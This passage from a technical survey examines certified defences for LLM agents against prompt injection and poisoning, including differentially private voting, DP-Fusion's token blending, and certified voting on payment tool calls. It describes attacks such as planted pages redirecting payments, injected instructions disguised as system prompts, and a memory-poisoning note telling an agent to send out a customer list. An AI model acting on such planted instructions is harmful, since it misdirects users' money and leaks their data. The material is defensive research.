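Larger groups produce fewer votes, so noise is more likely to change the result. If the assistant reads its ten pages in five pairs and all five votes go to the right account, the wrong account still wins 9.2% of the time at $\epsilon = 1$, compared with 1.2% when it reads each page separately and all ten votes agree. An exact count never picks the wrong account in a unanimous vote.

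### Releasing a winner only when it is stable

A noisy vote sometimes returns the wrong account with no attacker present. A stability test returns either the exact winner or no answer. The approach comes from *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* (2013), which applied it to choosing statistical models. In Vadhan's version, the software does the following:

1. It finds the smallest number of documents that someone would have to replace to change the winner. Call this number $d$.
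2. It adds Laplace noise of scale $1/\epsilon$ to $d$.
3. If the result is above $1 + \ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$, it releases the exact winner. Otherwise it refuses to answer.

The test needs noise because a document can affect whether the assistant answers, as well as what it answers. The term $\delta$ accounts for the chance that noise lets a winner pass the test even though one document could reverse the result. In that case $d = 1$, and the test passes with probability $\delta/2$.

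With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 1$ in 10,000, the threshold is about 10.2. In the 8–2 vote, three replacements can force a tie, so $d = 3$. The noise would have to exceed 7.2 for the result to pass, which happens about once in 2,700 runs. Even a unanimous vote of ten pages passes only 0.3% of the time. A unanimous vote of 21 pages passes 77% of the time. Vadhan's condition for almost certain release requires a lead of more than 40 votes.

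Refusing is usually safer than paying the wrong account, but on ten pages a refusal rule without noise would work much better. Suppose the assistant pays only when the lead exceeds $2k'$. With a budget of two corrupt pages, it would always pay on the 8–2 vote, and no attacker within the budget could have changed the account. An attacker could still cause a refusal, since replacing one page would reduce the lead from six to four. Keeping the pages secret would require noise to hide the switch from paying to refusing, because it reveals something about the replaced page. A user who only wants to prevent wrong payments may not mind the occasional extra refusal.

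### The first robustness proofs from privacy

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to connect differential privacy with robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a model. It treats an image as a database and its pixels as records. The paper's system, PixelDP, adds noise at or near the start of an image classifier, runs the classifier many times, and chooses the label with the highest average score.

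If each run satisfies the privacy inequality, an attacker can change each average score only by a limited amount. The chosen label, with average score $p_1$, stays the same under any permitted change to the image if

$$p_1 > e^{2\epsilon} p_2 + (1 + e^{\epsilon})\delta,$$

where $p_2$ is the highest average score among the other labels. The factor is $e^{2\epsilon}$ because the attacker can lower $p_1$ and raise $p_2$ at once. The result is a guarantee that the label is unchanged, even though the privacy inequality alone limits only a change in probability. With exact averages, $\delta$ adds no chance of failure. In practice the system estimates the averages from repeated runs, which leaves a small chance of error, as with sampled votes.

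On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Lecuyer and colleagues certified 60% accuracy against changes of total size up to 0.1, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. The noise reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 77.5% to 69%. Their defence was the first certified one to work on networks large enough for ImageNet, because its proof concerns only the noise and the layers before it.

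The same condition can certify the most likely result of a noisy vote. In the 8–2 vote at $\epsilon = 1$, the two accounts win with probabilities of 93.8% and 6.2%, a ratio of 15. This certifies the result against one corrupt document, which requires a ratio above $e^2$, or 7.4. It doesn't certify the result against two, which requires a ratio above $e^4$, or 55, and no other scale of Laplace noise would change that. Counting the votes directly does certify the result against two corrupt documents. The privacy argument is more useful for systems like image classifiers, where there is no simple count to check.

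*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies the group bound to attackers who alter training data. The attacker knows the data and the learning method, including the noise distribution, but not the random values drawn. To multiply the probability of a harmful result by $r$, the attacker must alter at least $\ln(r)/\epsilon$ items, rounded up. Raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half therefore takes at least nine items at $\epsilon = 1$, or 86 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. When $\delta$ is above zero, the protection is weaker, and a finite number of altered items may give the attacker complete success.

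Ma and colleagues also built attacks on private learners. With 317 training points and $\epsilon = 0.1$, altering ten points had little effect, but attacks became stronger as more points were altered. In a set of 1,598 wines, altering 100 pushed the predicted quality of a poor wine substantially towards the attacker's target. With $\epsilon = 1$, the bound allowed a factor of $e^{100}$, which is too large to offer any protection.

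All of the attacks had less effect than the bound allowed. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose because it ignores how the learner works, or that better attacks may exist. A loose bound alone can produce such a gap. In the 8–2 example of the noisy vote, replacing one page raises the error rate to 13.5%, while the general bound allows 16.9%.

### Private retrieval in practice

Some systems already apply differential privacy to retrieved documents to keep those documents secret. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built one called DP-KSA for databases such as medical or legal records. Like RobustRAG's keyword method, it counts how many of the model's separate answers contain each word. It adds noise when choosing how many words to keep, then uses a noisy stability test to check whether the count for the last word kept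 is far enough above the count for the next. If it is, the model answers the question again with those words and no documents; otherwise, it answers from memory.

The system retrieves 80 documents for each question, which requires 80 short model calls before the final answer. In tests, adding documents made little difference between 10 and 40, because the signal was too weak to overcome the noise. Scores improved between 40 and 80 and then levelled off.

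Tang and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions from each of two standard sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with $\delta = 1$ in 10,000. They scored answers with F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. On Natural Questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 21.7 with no documents, 22.6 at $\epsilon = 2$ and 25.2 at $\epsilon = 8$. At $\epsilon = 1$, models generally did no better than with no documents, probably because the stability test often failed. On TriviaQA, the same Llama model scored 55.1 with no documents and 56.9 at $\epsilon = 5$. Larger models made better use of the keywords, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at $\epsilon = 3$ nearly matched ordinary retrieval, which has no privacy protection.

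The smaller gains could be partly chance, since each test had only 100 questions. Differential privacy appears to be rarely used outside research. Ganesh, More and colleagues surveyed 11 public tools for protecting users' prompts and found none that used it (*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, 2026).

DP-KSA's threat model covers someone who sends questions and tries to extract the documents from the answers. Tang and colleagues did not test planted documents, but their theorem also limits what one planted document can do, because its guarantee holds when any one document is replaced by any other. At $\epsilon = 2$, where retrieval added less than one point on Natural Questions, one planted document could raise the chance of a harmful reply from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8.4 in 10,000, including $\delta$. At $\epsilon = 8$, where retrieval added 3.5 points,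 it could raise that chance to at most about 30%. With two planted documents among the 80, the exponent doubles to 16 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

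## Blending predictions made with and without the untrusted text

In DP-KSA, the model writes the final answer without seeing any document. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) lets the model read the untrusted text while it writes. To limit how far that text can shift the prediction for each token, it runs the model with and without the text and blends the two predictions. Thareja and colleagues built it mainly to rewrite documents without revealing names, dates and other personal details, but they also propose it as a defence against prompt injection.

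### One token at a time

The software first marks the text whose influence it should limit, such as a web page about the plumber. It then repeats four steps until the reply is complete.

1. The model reads the context without the marked text, followed by the reply so far, and gives every possible next token a probability. Call this the clean prediction, $Q$.
2. The model reads the context with the marked text in place, followed by the same partial reply, and produces a second prediction, $P$.
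3. The software forms the blend $P_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$. It uses the largest weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, that keeps the blend within a set distance of $Q$.
4. It draws the next token at random from the blend and adds it to the reply.

A weight of 0 ignores the marked text, and a weight of 1 gives the undefended model.

Suppose the user's trusted address book lists the workshop on Mill Lane, but an untrusted web page lists it on Harbour Road. After the words "The workshop is on", the prediction made without the page gives "Mill" a 99% probability and "Harbour" 1%. With the page in the context, these probabilities are reversed. If the two predictions are weighted equally, the assistant would write "Harbour" half the time.

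### Rényi divergence and the search for the weight

The system measures distance with the Rényi divergence. For an order $\alpha > 1$, the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_x Q(x) \left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The Rényi divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when $P$ makes some tokens much more likely than $Q$ does. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios of $P$ to $Q$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which ordinary differential privacy caps at $\epsilon$. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed limiting the divergence at a finite order instead, partly because this makes it simple to add up influence over many steps.

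DP-Fusion uses order 2, where the sum is just $\sum_x P(x)^2/Q(x)$. Putting the blend in place of $P$ gives

$$e^{D_2(P_\lambda \| Q)} = 1 + \lambda^2 \sum_x \frac{(P(x) - Q(x))^2}{Q(x)},$$

so the divergence rises with the weight. The software also checks the divergence in the opposite direction, of $Q$ from the blend, and requires both to stay within a budget $b$ for each token. (Thareja and colleagues write this budget as $\alpha\beta$.)

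The software finds the largest permitted weight by binary search between 0 and 1. It first tries one half. If that blend is within budget, it next tries three quarters, and otherwise one quarter. After 14 halvings of the interval, it has located the weight to within 1/10,000, and it uses the lower end of the remaining interval so as not to exceed the budget. The search needs only arithmetic on the two predictions, with no further model calls.

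In the address example, the sum in the formula is about 97. A budget of 0.01 allows a weight of about 0.01, which raises the probability of "Harbour" from 1% to 2%. A budget of 1.0 allows a weight of 0.13, which raises the probability to 14%. Any budget above about 4.6 allows the full weight, so the page affects the answer as much as it would with no defence.

### The bound for a whole reply

Both predictions continue from the same partial reply, so an attacker who changes an early token can also influence later ones. Once the reply contains "Harbour", even the prediction made without the untrusted text will probably continue with "Road". The reply as a whole can therefore shift by more than the bound on each token.

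Mironov proves that the total divergence is at most the sum of the budgets for each step, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If the software marks one block of text and allows a divergence of $b$ per token, a reply of $T$ tokens has a total divergence $D$ of at most $Tb$.

The software can also mark several blocks separately, for instance ten web pages. It then makes eleven predictions per token: the clean one, and one for each page added on its own. It blends each page's prediction with the clean one and averages the ten blends. For $m$ blocks, the theorem in *DP-Fusion* states that a reply of $T$ tokens is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private when someone adds or removes any one block, with

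$$\epsilon = \frac{T}{\alpha - 1} \ln\left(\frac{m-1}{m} + \frac{1}{m}\, e^{4(\alpha-1)\beta}\right) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}.$$

For the proof, Thareja and colleagues refer to *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024), which blends a public model with models fine-tuned on separate parts of a private dataset. The exponent in that paper's proof is $4(\alpha-1)\alpha\beta$, which at order 2 is twice the one printed in *DP-Fusion*. With eight blocks, 900 tokens, $\delta = 0.001$ and a budget of 0.10 per token, the printed formula gives an $\epsilon$ of about 31 and the original gives about 61. Thareja and colleagues report 66 at that budget, so they seem to have used the larger exponent, and a defender should too.

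The last term of the formula comes from converting a Rényi bound into the usual $(\epsilon, \delta)$ form. At order 2 with $\delta = 0.001$, it adds 6.9 to $\epsilon$ before the model writes any tokens. A defender who only wants to limit the text's influence can skip the conversion and use the Rényi divergence directly.

### What the bound gives a defender

Take any outcome, such as a reply that gives Harbour Road as the address. Let $q$ be its probability without the marked text and $p$ its probability with that text in the blend. The replies that make up this outcome contribute at least $p^2/q$ to the sum inside the order-2 divergence, and the whole sum is at most $e^D$. So $p^2/q \le e^D$, or

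$$p \le \sqrt{e^{D} q}.$$

This is the order-2 case of a bound that Mironov proves for every order, $p \le (e^D q)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. The table shows the highest probability the bound allows for different reply lengths and budgets.

| Probability without the text | 20 tokens at 0.01 ($D = 0.2$) | 900 tokens at 0.01 ($D = 9$) | 20 tokens at 1.0 ($D = 20$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11% | No limit | No limit |
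| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 90% | No limit |
| 1 in a million | 0.11% | 9% | No limit |
| 1 in a billion | 0.003% | 0.3% | 70% |

At a budget of 1.0, $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so the bound for a 20-token reply limits only outcomes whose probability was already below about 2 in a billion. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance has no protection once the total divergence passes 13.8. A reply reaches that total after 14 tokens at a budget of 1.0 and after about 1,400 tokens at 0.01, and an agent may write many replies and tool calls in one run.

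Even the first column gives weak protection against very rare outcomes. With $D = 0.2$, an attacker might raise a one-in-a-million outcome to about one in 900, whereas ordinary differential privacy with $\epsilon = 0.2$ would cap it at 1.2 in a million. A finite-order divergence averages over outcomes, so a very rare outcome can become hundreds of times more likely while hardly changing the total. A higher order reduces this problem. At order 3, the same total divergence would cap the outcome at about one in 9,000. But a given blend's order-3 divergence is at least as large as its order-2 divergence, so the software might have to use a smaller weight to stay within the same budget.

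The bound has a practical advantage over those for noisy voting because the operator can measure the clean probability by running the model many times with the marked text removed. In the noisy voting bounds, the clean probability refers to an unpoisoned set of documents that the operator may never have seen. Measuring very rare outcomes would take too many runs, but the software could instead calculate the clean probability of one particular reply by multiplying the clean probabilities of its tokens.

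Flemings and colleagues prove their result only for plain random sampling. Many systems instead pick the most likely token every time, or sample from a shortlist of likely tokens. If the marked text raises a token's probability from 49% to 51%, the divergence is tiny, but a system that always picks the most likely token will switch from never writing it to always writing it.

### Honest pages face the same limit

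If the software marks all ten pages about the plumber as one block, the bound holds no matter how many of them an attacker wrote, whereas voting works only if the attacker wrote fewer than half of the useful ones. The bound only requires the software to mark all text that an attacker might control. This should be easier than finding personal details in a document, because the software has a record of which text came from a tool.

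The drawback is that the clean prediction then contains no pages. Suppose the address book has no entry for the plumber, and all ten pages correctly give Mill Lane. Without the pages, the model can only guess, and might give "Mill" a probability of one in 10,000. For a single token, a slightly sharper version of the bound is

$$p \le q + \sqrt{q(1-q)(e^{b} - 1)}.$$

The blend can therefore give "Mill" a probability of at most 0.11% at a budget of 0.01, and 1.3% at a budget of 1.0. The assistant would almost never state the correct address, though a simple vote over the same pages would return it every time. The blend ignores whether pages agree, and if the model gives a fact low probability without the pages, the blend restricts that fact equally whether it is true or false.

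Marking each page as a separate block doesn't remove this ceiling, because the ceiling applies to each blend and therefore to their average. Separate marking also means that no prediction uses two pages together, which makes it hard to answer questions that require combining facts from different documents.

### The injection test

Thareja and colleagues tested the defence on Qwen 2.5 7B, using 100 questions from HotpotQA, each with several retrieved passages. In one passage they planted an instruction telling the model to say a fixed phrase before anything else, and disguised it with the formatting that normally surrounds a system prompt. They tried ten short phrases, most of them menacing, with each question, making 1,000 attacked prompts. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the phrase word for word.

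The middle column below shows the average success rate over the ten phrases. The right-hand column shows the single-token bound for a token with a one-in-a-million chance in the clean prediction.

| Budget per token | Measured attack success | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.13% |
| 5.0 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 12.8% | 15% |
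| 100 | 51.9% | No limit |
| No defence | 51.2% | No limit |

The paper's main text gives the undefended success rate as at least 90%, but the detailed results give an average of 51.2%. Only one phrase reached 90%, and the least successful worked 3% of the time. At a budget of 100, the success rate was 0.7 points higher than with no defence. Chance is a simpler explanation than Thareja and colleagues' suspicion that blending weakens the model's safety training. A gap that small is well within the random variation of 1,000 trials, and a budget of 100 leaves the model practically undefended.

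The zero at a budget of 1.0 is a good measured result, but the proof for a whole reply doesn't explain it, because after 20 tokens its bound no longer limits most outcomes. A bound on just the tokens of one phrase might. For a five-token phrase, the divergence over those tokens is at most 5. If the phrase has a one-in-a-billion chance at the start of a reply under the clean prediction, it has at most a 0.04% chance there under the blend. But Thareja and colleagues report neither the phrases' clean probabilities nor the length of the replies, so nobody can do this calculation from the published results.

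The right-hand column suggests that the first token of a menacing phrase may be the main obstacle, because such a phrase is a very unlikely way to begin an answer to a factual question. At a budget of 1.0, the blend rarely produces a token that unlikely. The one-in-a-million figure is only an assumption, though, and the similarity between the two columns doesn't confirm it.

If this explanation is right, the test used a kind of attack that is easy for the system to stop. An attacker who wants the assistant to choose the wrong one of two plausible account numbers doesn't need an unlikely token. Suppose the clean prediction gives the wrong account a 10% chance and a single token decides between them. At a budget of 1.0, the attacker may be able to raise that chance to 49%. The test also counted an attack as successful only if the reply repeated the phrase word for word, so replies that reworded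 the phrase or gave a false answer to the question counted as failed attacks. The test involved no tool calls, and the researchers used a fixed form of planted instruction without adapting it to the defence.

A more basic problem is that the software made the clean prediction by removing only the poisoned passage, which had to be identified in advance. An operator who knew which passage was poisoned could delete it, which would stop the attack completely with half the computation. Thareja and colleagues suggest that a real system could treat each retrieved passage as a separate block, but they didn't test this against injection. It would also restrict the unpoisoned passages.

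This test also didn't measure whether the model answered the HotpotQA questions correctly, so the results don't show how much the protection reduced the model's usefulness, even in the favourable case where every honest passage kept its full influence.

### How much of the text gets through

The privacy experiments offer some evidence about that drawback. Thareja and colleagues had the same Qwen model paraphrase 100 documents from the European Court of Human Rights, in which human annotators had marked eight kinds of personal information. They measured perplexity, which is 1 when the model predicts the original document perfectly and rises as its predictions get worse.

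The model scored 1.03 with the full document and 1.46 with the marked text removed. With DP-Fusion, it scored 1.459 at a budget of 0.01 and 1.426 at 0.10, so the larger budget recovered only about 8% of the difference. When GPT-4o-mini judged which of two paraphrases kept more of the original information, DP-Fusion beat simple removal 45% of the time at the smaller budget and 56% at the larger. These figures are close to what would happen if the marked text had no effect.

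Attacks that tried to recover the personal details had similar results. The attacker had to pick the right details from five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The strongest attack succeeded 63% of the time on paraphrases of the full document and 28% on paraphrases made without the marked text. With DP-Fusion, it succeeded between 25% and 31% of the time at budgets from 0.01 to 0.10. These low rates are good for protecting secrets, but they also mean that few facts from the marked text reach the reply, even when an agent needs them.

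Larger budgets let the marked text affect the output much more. In another test, Thareja and colleagues paraphrased 100 short excerpts from the same court documents, treating all the personal details as one block, and had the model answer a four-option question about each paraphrase. Accuracy was 98% with the full text and 34% with the marked text removed. It stayed between 36% and 38% for budgets up to 0.1, then rose to 60% at 5.0 and 85% at 10. The pattern was the same for a set of medical case reports in which more than half of the characters were marked. On a scale where 1 means identical, the paraphrases' similarity to the original was 0.50 at a budget of 0.01, 0.63 at 5.0 and 0.83 at 10, compared with 0.84 for paraphrases of the full text.

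Attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time at a budget of 5.0, but usefulness was measured on a different task, so the results don't establish that this setting is a good compromise. At 5.0 per token, the bound no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome by the third token. The evidence for protection is therefore the measured attack rate, which comes from ten phrases and one style of injection. For replies of ordinary length, the bound is useful only at budgets close to 0.01, where the model wrote almost as if it had never read the marked text.

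## From one answer to a sequence of tool calls

The guarantees so far cover one answer to one question. Paying the plumber takes a tool call with the right account and amount, and after each call the assistant reads the result and acts again. Voting fails when only one document contains a fact. If several documents contain the same facts, voting extends fairly easily to a single call, but less well to a whole task, because one uncertified step can change everything after it.

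### Voting on a tool and its arguments

Tool names are easy to count because the software gives the model one document at a time and the model picks a tool from a fixed list. Arguments are harder to count because two calls that mean the same thing may not match character for character.

Amounts, dates and account numbers have a standard form, so a program can convert "€240.00" and "240 EUR" to the same value before counting. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for payments in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, comparing amounts as numbers and accounts by their letters and digits alone. Names caused some trouble because one supplier's name contained Cyrillic letters, which the models sometimes copied and sometimes rewrote in Latin script. Claude Haiku 4.5 was so inconsistent that the system declined to pay in 4% of cases.

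The software can offer a short list of email recipients from the user's address book, but the body of an email has no standard form or short list of options. For the body, the software can fill a template with the values that won their votes, or have the model write the text from only the user's request and those values. The documents then affect the body only through the votes, so the certificates for those votes also cover the body.

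Counting each argument separately can produce a call that no document supports. Suppose three documents list these payments:

| Payee | Account | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Plumbing | 4417 | 240 euros |
| Mill Plumbing | 9020 | 310 euros |
| Hill Plumbing | 4417 | 310 euros |

Voting on each value separately selects Mill Plumbing, 4417 and 310 euros, a combination that appears in none of the proposed calls. Counting complete calls avoids this, but it splits the vote three ways. Pandey and colleagues instead have the software fix the type of action, the transaction, the eligible sources and the maximum amount before it reads any untrusted text. Documents can only fill in the remaining values, so an attacker can't win the vote by describing a different bill.

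Certificates for separate arguments can be combined. If every argument's winning value leads by more than $2k'$ votes, no $k'$ documents can change any argument, so the whole call stays the same. This works because each certificate holds even if the attacker rewrites everything in those $k'$ documents at once.

Proofs that each vary one part of the input while holding the rest fixed don't combine into a proof that covers changes to several parts at once. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a record with a risk score of 0.46 and a label saying the score came from a credit check. The rules allow a transaction at scores up to 0.60 if the source is a credit check, but only up to 0.52 if it is a sanctions screen. The score may be off by 0.10, and the label may be wrong. If only the score is wrong, it could be as high as 0.56, which is still below 0.60. If only the label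 is wrong, the score of 0.46 is still below 0.52. But if both are wrong, the true score could be 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, so the transaction isn't safe even though it passes both separate checks.

Pandey and colleagues can certify closer votes than the earlier rule allows because they assume that every honest source reports the true value. Suppose five sources split 3–2 and the attacker controls at most two. At least one of the three must be honest, so their value is correct. In general, $N$ sources can support a correct payment despite any $k'$ corruptions if $N > 2k'$. The earlier rule would require all five sources to agree, since the lead must exceed four. But that rule allows honest pages to be out of date, whereas one outdated directory entry breaks Pandey and colleagues' assumption. They also assume that the model reads every honest document correctly.

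The experiment used payments with five source documents, one of which could contain an injection. Each of five models handled 80 payments, 54 of them under attack. Four models followed the injection every time they read the corrupted document alone. When those four read all five documents together, they proposed the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. The fifth model, Claude Opus 4.8, resisted every time. With voting, the system made no wrong payments, whichever model it used.

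The test alone would be modest evidence, because no failures in 54 attacks is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5.6%. The injections also came from three fixed families, and nobody adapted them to the live models. The theorem provides stronger support, as long as its assumptions hold.

### An unchanged call and a forbidden call

An operator may not need every detail of a call to stay the same. It may be enough to prove that an attacker can't cause one particular harmful call. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, call these two properties stability and validity. An output is stable if no attack within the budget can change it, and valid if no attack within the budget can turn it into an output on a list of harmful ones.

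Their certificates concern poisoned training data, so they offer no protection against a planted web page. They use the partition voting described earlier, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the output. The arithmetic depends only on how many votes an attacker can change, so it also works when the voters are documents.

Suppose the plumber's account is decided by a vote across 20 documents. Eleven give 4417, eight give 9020 and one has no information. Rewriting two documents can change the count from 11–8 to 9–10, so the stability certificate covers only one rewritten document.

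If the attacker wants the money to go to account 6655, which no document mentions, rewriting six documents gives 6655 six votes. The other two accounts still have at least 13 votes between them, so one of them has at least seven and 6655 loses. With seven rewrites, the attacker can take five votes from 4417 and two from 9020, and 6655 wins 7–6–6. The validity certificate therefore covers six rewritten documents, and it holds for any account that started with no votes.

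It doesn't cover 9020, which an attacker can cause with two documents. Validity also requires someone to specify in advance what counts as harmful. For a payment, every account except the right one is harmful, and the assistant reads the documents to find out which one is right. The idea suits actions the task never needs, such as deleting files or forwarding the user's invoices.

A model writes text one token at a time, so a certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine are unchanged. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have all the models vote on each token before any of them continues, and use the smallest certificate in the sequence for the whole text. With 20 voting models of a billion parameters each, the stability certificate covered on average about the first six tokens against one altered training example, and half a token against nine altered examples. The validity certificate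 for a specific harmful text covered about 21 tokens against one altered example and nine tokens against nine altered examples.

In another test, on tool calling, 50,000 training examples were split among 500 small models. In the median case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to cause a different valid call. This certificate could be at most about 250, so the models were nearly unanimous. However, they chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, and a wrong choice can have just as large a certificate.

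Ghitu and Wicker obtain larger certificates for conversations by counting an attack as successful only if the poisoned output persists in every turn. This criterion may suit a chatbot whose user asks "Are you sure?", but it doesn't suit an agent that makes payments, because a single payment to the wrong account loses the money.

### How risk grows over the steps of a task

The rule for tokens also applies to tool calls. If the first action is certified unchanged, the second step starts from the same history it would have had without the attacker, and so on. A task in which every step is certified against $k'$ corrupt documents can therefore withstand $k'$ corrupt documents at each step.

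Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that if one step lacks a certificate and an attacker can change the action there, the certificates for the other steps give no useful guarantee for the final result. Their paper covers agents that play games and control simple machines.

The table shows how guarantees weaken as the number of steps grows. The certificate columns apply if each step gets a certificate independently of the others. The last two columns apply if each step is differentially private with $\epsilon = 0.5$, with these values added by basic composition. The last column gives an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome when an attacker replaces one document, if that outcome has a 1 in 10,000 chance on clean documents. The final row uses 18 steps because AgentDojo benchmark tasks require up to 18 tool calls,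 according to *IPIGuard* (2025).

| Steps | Tasks certified throughout, at 90% per step | At 99% per step | Total $\epsilon$ | Ceiling for the harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 0.5 | 0.016% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 2.5 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 5 | 1.5% |
| 18 | 15% | 83% | 9 | 81% |

Independence between steps is only a convenient assumption. If 90% of tasks are certified at each step, the share certified through all ten could be anywhere from 90%, if the same tasks lack a certificate each time, to zero, if different tasks lack one at each step. A rate of 90% per step is also optimistic. At the 71% that RobustRAG certified on multiple-choice questions, ten independent steps would leave about 3% of tasks certified throughout.

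When a system certifies votes from random samples, the chances of error also add up. If ten certificates each have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. Keeping that chance to 5% requires 99.5% confidence at each step, which takes more samples.

For differential privacy, the more advanced composition rules don't help with so few steps. At $\delta$ = 1 in 10,000, the standard advanced rule gives a total of about 10 for ten steps, twice what the basic rule gives. The totals in the table apply to a document that influences every step, which is normal because the software keeps old tool results in the context. If the software dropped each document after one step, that document's total would be only 0.5, but an attacker with one page at each of ten steps would still reach a total of 5.

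The number of steps must also have a limit that the documents can't change. Otherwise, planted text could weaken the guarantee by making the agent retry. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) fixes the number of private model calls in advance and counts every retry and empty output against it. Even so, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, lists accounting across a whole session as an open problem.

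**Certifying the result of a whole run.** A guarantee might last longer if it allowed harmless actions to change. Kumar and colleagues certify an agent's total reward instead of each action. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is far away. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the numbers that the agent observes, and the attacker has one budget for the whole game. Their proof allows the attacker to choose each change after seeing the agent's earlier actions, which ordinary smoothing proofs don't cover. However, the proof depends on the Gaussian noise, which has no obvious equivalent for emails and web pages.

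*COPA* (2022) certifies total reward for agents trained on poisoned data. It builds a tree of every sequence of actions the poisoning could cause and finds the lowest total reward in it, much as RobustRAG follows every reply an attacker could cause. If an attacker could choose between two actions at each of ten steps, the tree would contain 1,024 runs. Each run also needs the results its tool calls would return. A simulator can supply them, but you can't learn from a real bank what would have happened after 1,024 different sets of payments.

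Another option is to run the whole task several times and take a vote on the final answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested this with no attacker and found that a majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. An early wrong action often led every run to the same wrong answer. Accepting only unanimous answers raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 73.6% to 87.2%, but the system answered only about 54% of the questions. The runs all read the same sources, so the vote gives no certificate against a planted document.

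### How one action changes the next set of documents

An agent's actions also determine what it reads. Suppose an attacker planted one of the ten pages the assistant retrieves, and that page says the plumbing firm has changed its name to Harbour Plumbing Services. The assistant searches for the new name, and the attacker has written all ten pages that come back. A certificate for the second vote would still be mathematically correct, but its assumption of one corrupt page would be false.

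To keep the budget meaningful, the software has to certify the search query as well as the payment. It could build queries from a short list of names in the user's request, have the model read each page separately and cast one vote per page, and stop the task if the vote is too close. Any search that goes ahead is then the same one that clean documents would have produced. Designs that plan all the steps before reading any untrusted text avoid the problem more directly.

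Differential privacy handles changing queries better. Its composition rule holds for adaptive steps, as long as each step meets its privacy limit for every possible history. However, the guarantee must then account for all the attacker's documents that any query in the task could retrieve, not just those in the first ten results. If an attacker has ten such pages on the web and the total $\epsilon$ is 5, the exponent in the group bound is 50, which makes the guarantee useless.

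An attacker who runs a website or search service can also write the page after seeing the agent's request. A randomised defence must therefore draw fresh random numbers after the page arrives.

### When only one document contains the fact

Voting can't certify the amount of the plumber's bill if the corruption budget covers the only email that contains it. Pandey and colleagues prove that no method can safely act on such a fact without trusted information to check it against, because an honest email and a forged one asking for the same amount look identical. Reading the same email several times, or splitting it into paragraphs that vote, doesn't help because the attacker may have written all of it.

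Many ordinary tasks are like this. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in the file "bill-december-2023.txt". In the attacked version, the injection replaces the billing details the assistant needs. Pandey and colleagues point out that AgentDojo provides only one source for each fact, so their voting system would refuse to act throughout the benchmark.

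For real payments, they check such facts against trusted records. The account must match the payee's name at the bank and be on the buyer's list of approved accounts. The amount must not exceed what the buyer authorised by more than a small tolerance. These checks limit the damage but don't prove that the invoice is correct. If the buyer authorised up to 250 euros, a forged invoice for 250 will pass.

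Another approach is to limit how much the document can communicate. *L3M* (2026) describes a design in which a separate model with no access to tools or private files reads an untrusted bug report and answers one question about it. A program reduces the reply to one of three fixed words, and the agent sees only that word. The report can therefore pass at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information to the agent, provided delays and errors reveal nothing more. Ten such calls allow $3^{10}$ = 59,049 different sequences of replies. A hidden instruction can't get through, but a few bits can still do a lot of harm. For example, if the question is whether to pay an invoice, one word is enough to cause a wrong payment.

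Some facts have several sources, though fewer than a simple count suggests. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists. They counted lists from the same jurisdiction or body as one source, and found that about 25% of the entries had at least two sources and 15% had at least three. These figures may still be too high, because different authorities can rely on the same original information.

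They also looked at 450 software packages in npm, a public registry, and asked which source-code repository each package came from. About 16% appeared to have three pieces of evidence, but two of the three always came from GitHub, so an attacker who compromised the repository could forge both. None of the packages had three independent sources. With two sources, an agent can detect a disagreement and stop, but it can't determine which source is right.

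### Memory that lasts beyond one task

Many agents save notes and retrieve them in later sessions, so a planted document can affect their actions long after they read it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent summarises the page in its own words and saves the summary. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves what looks like its own harmless note.

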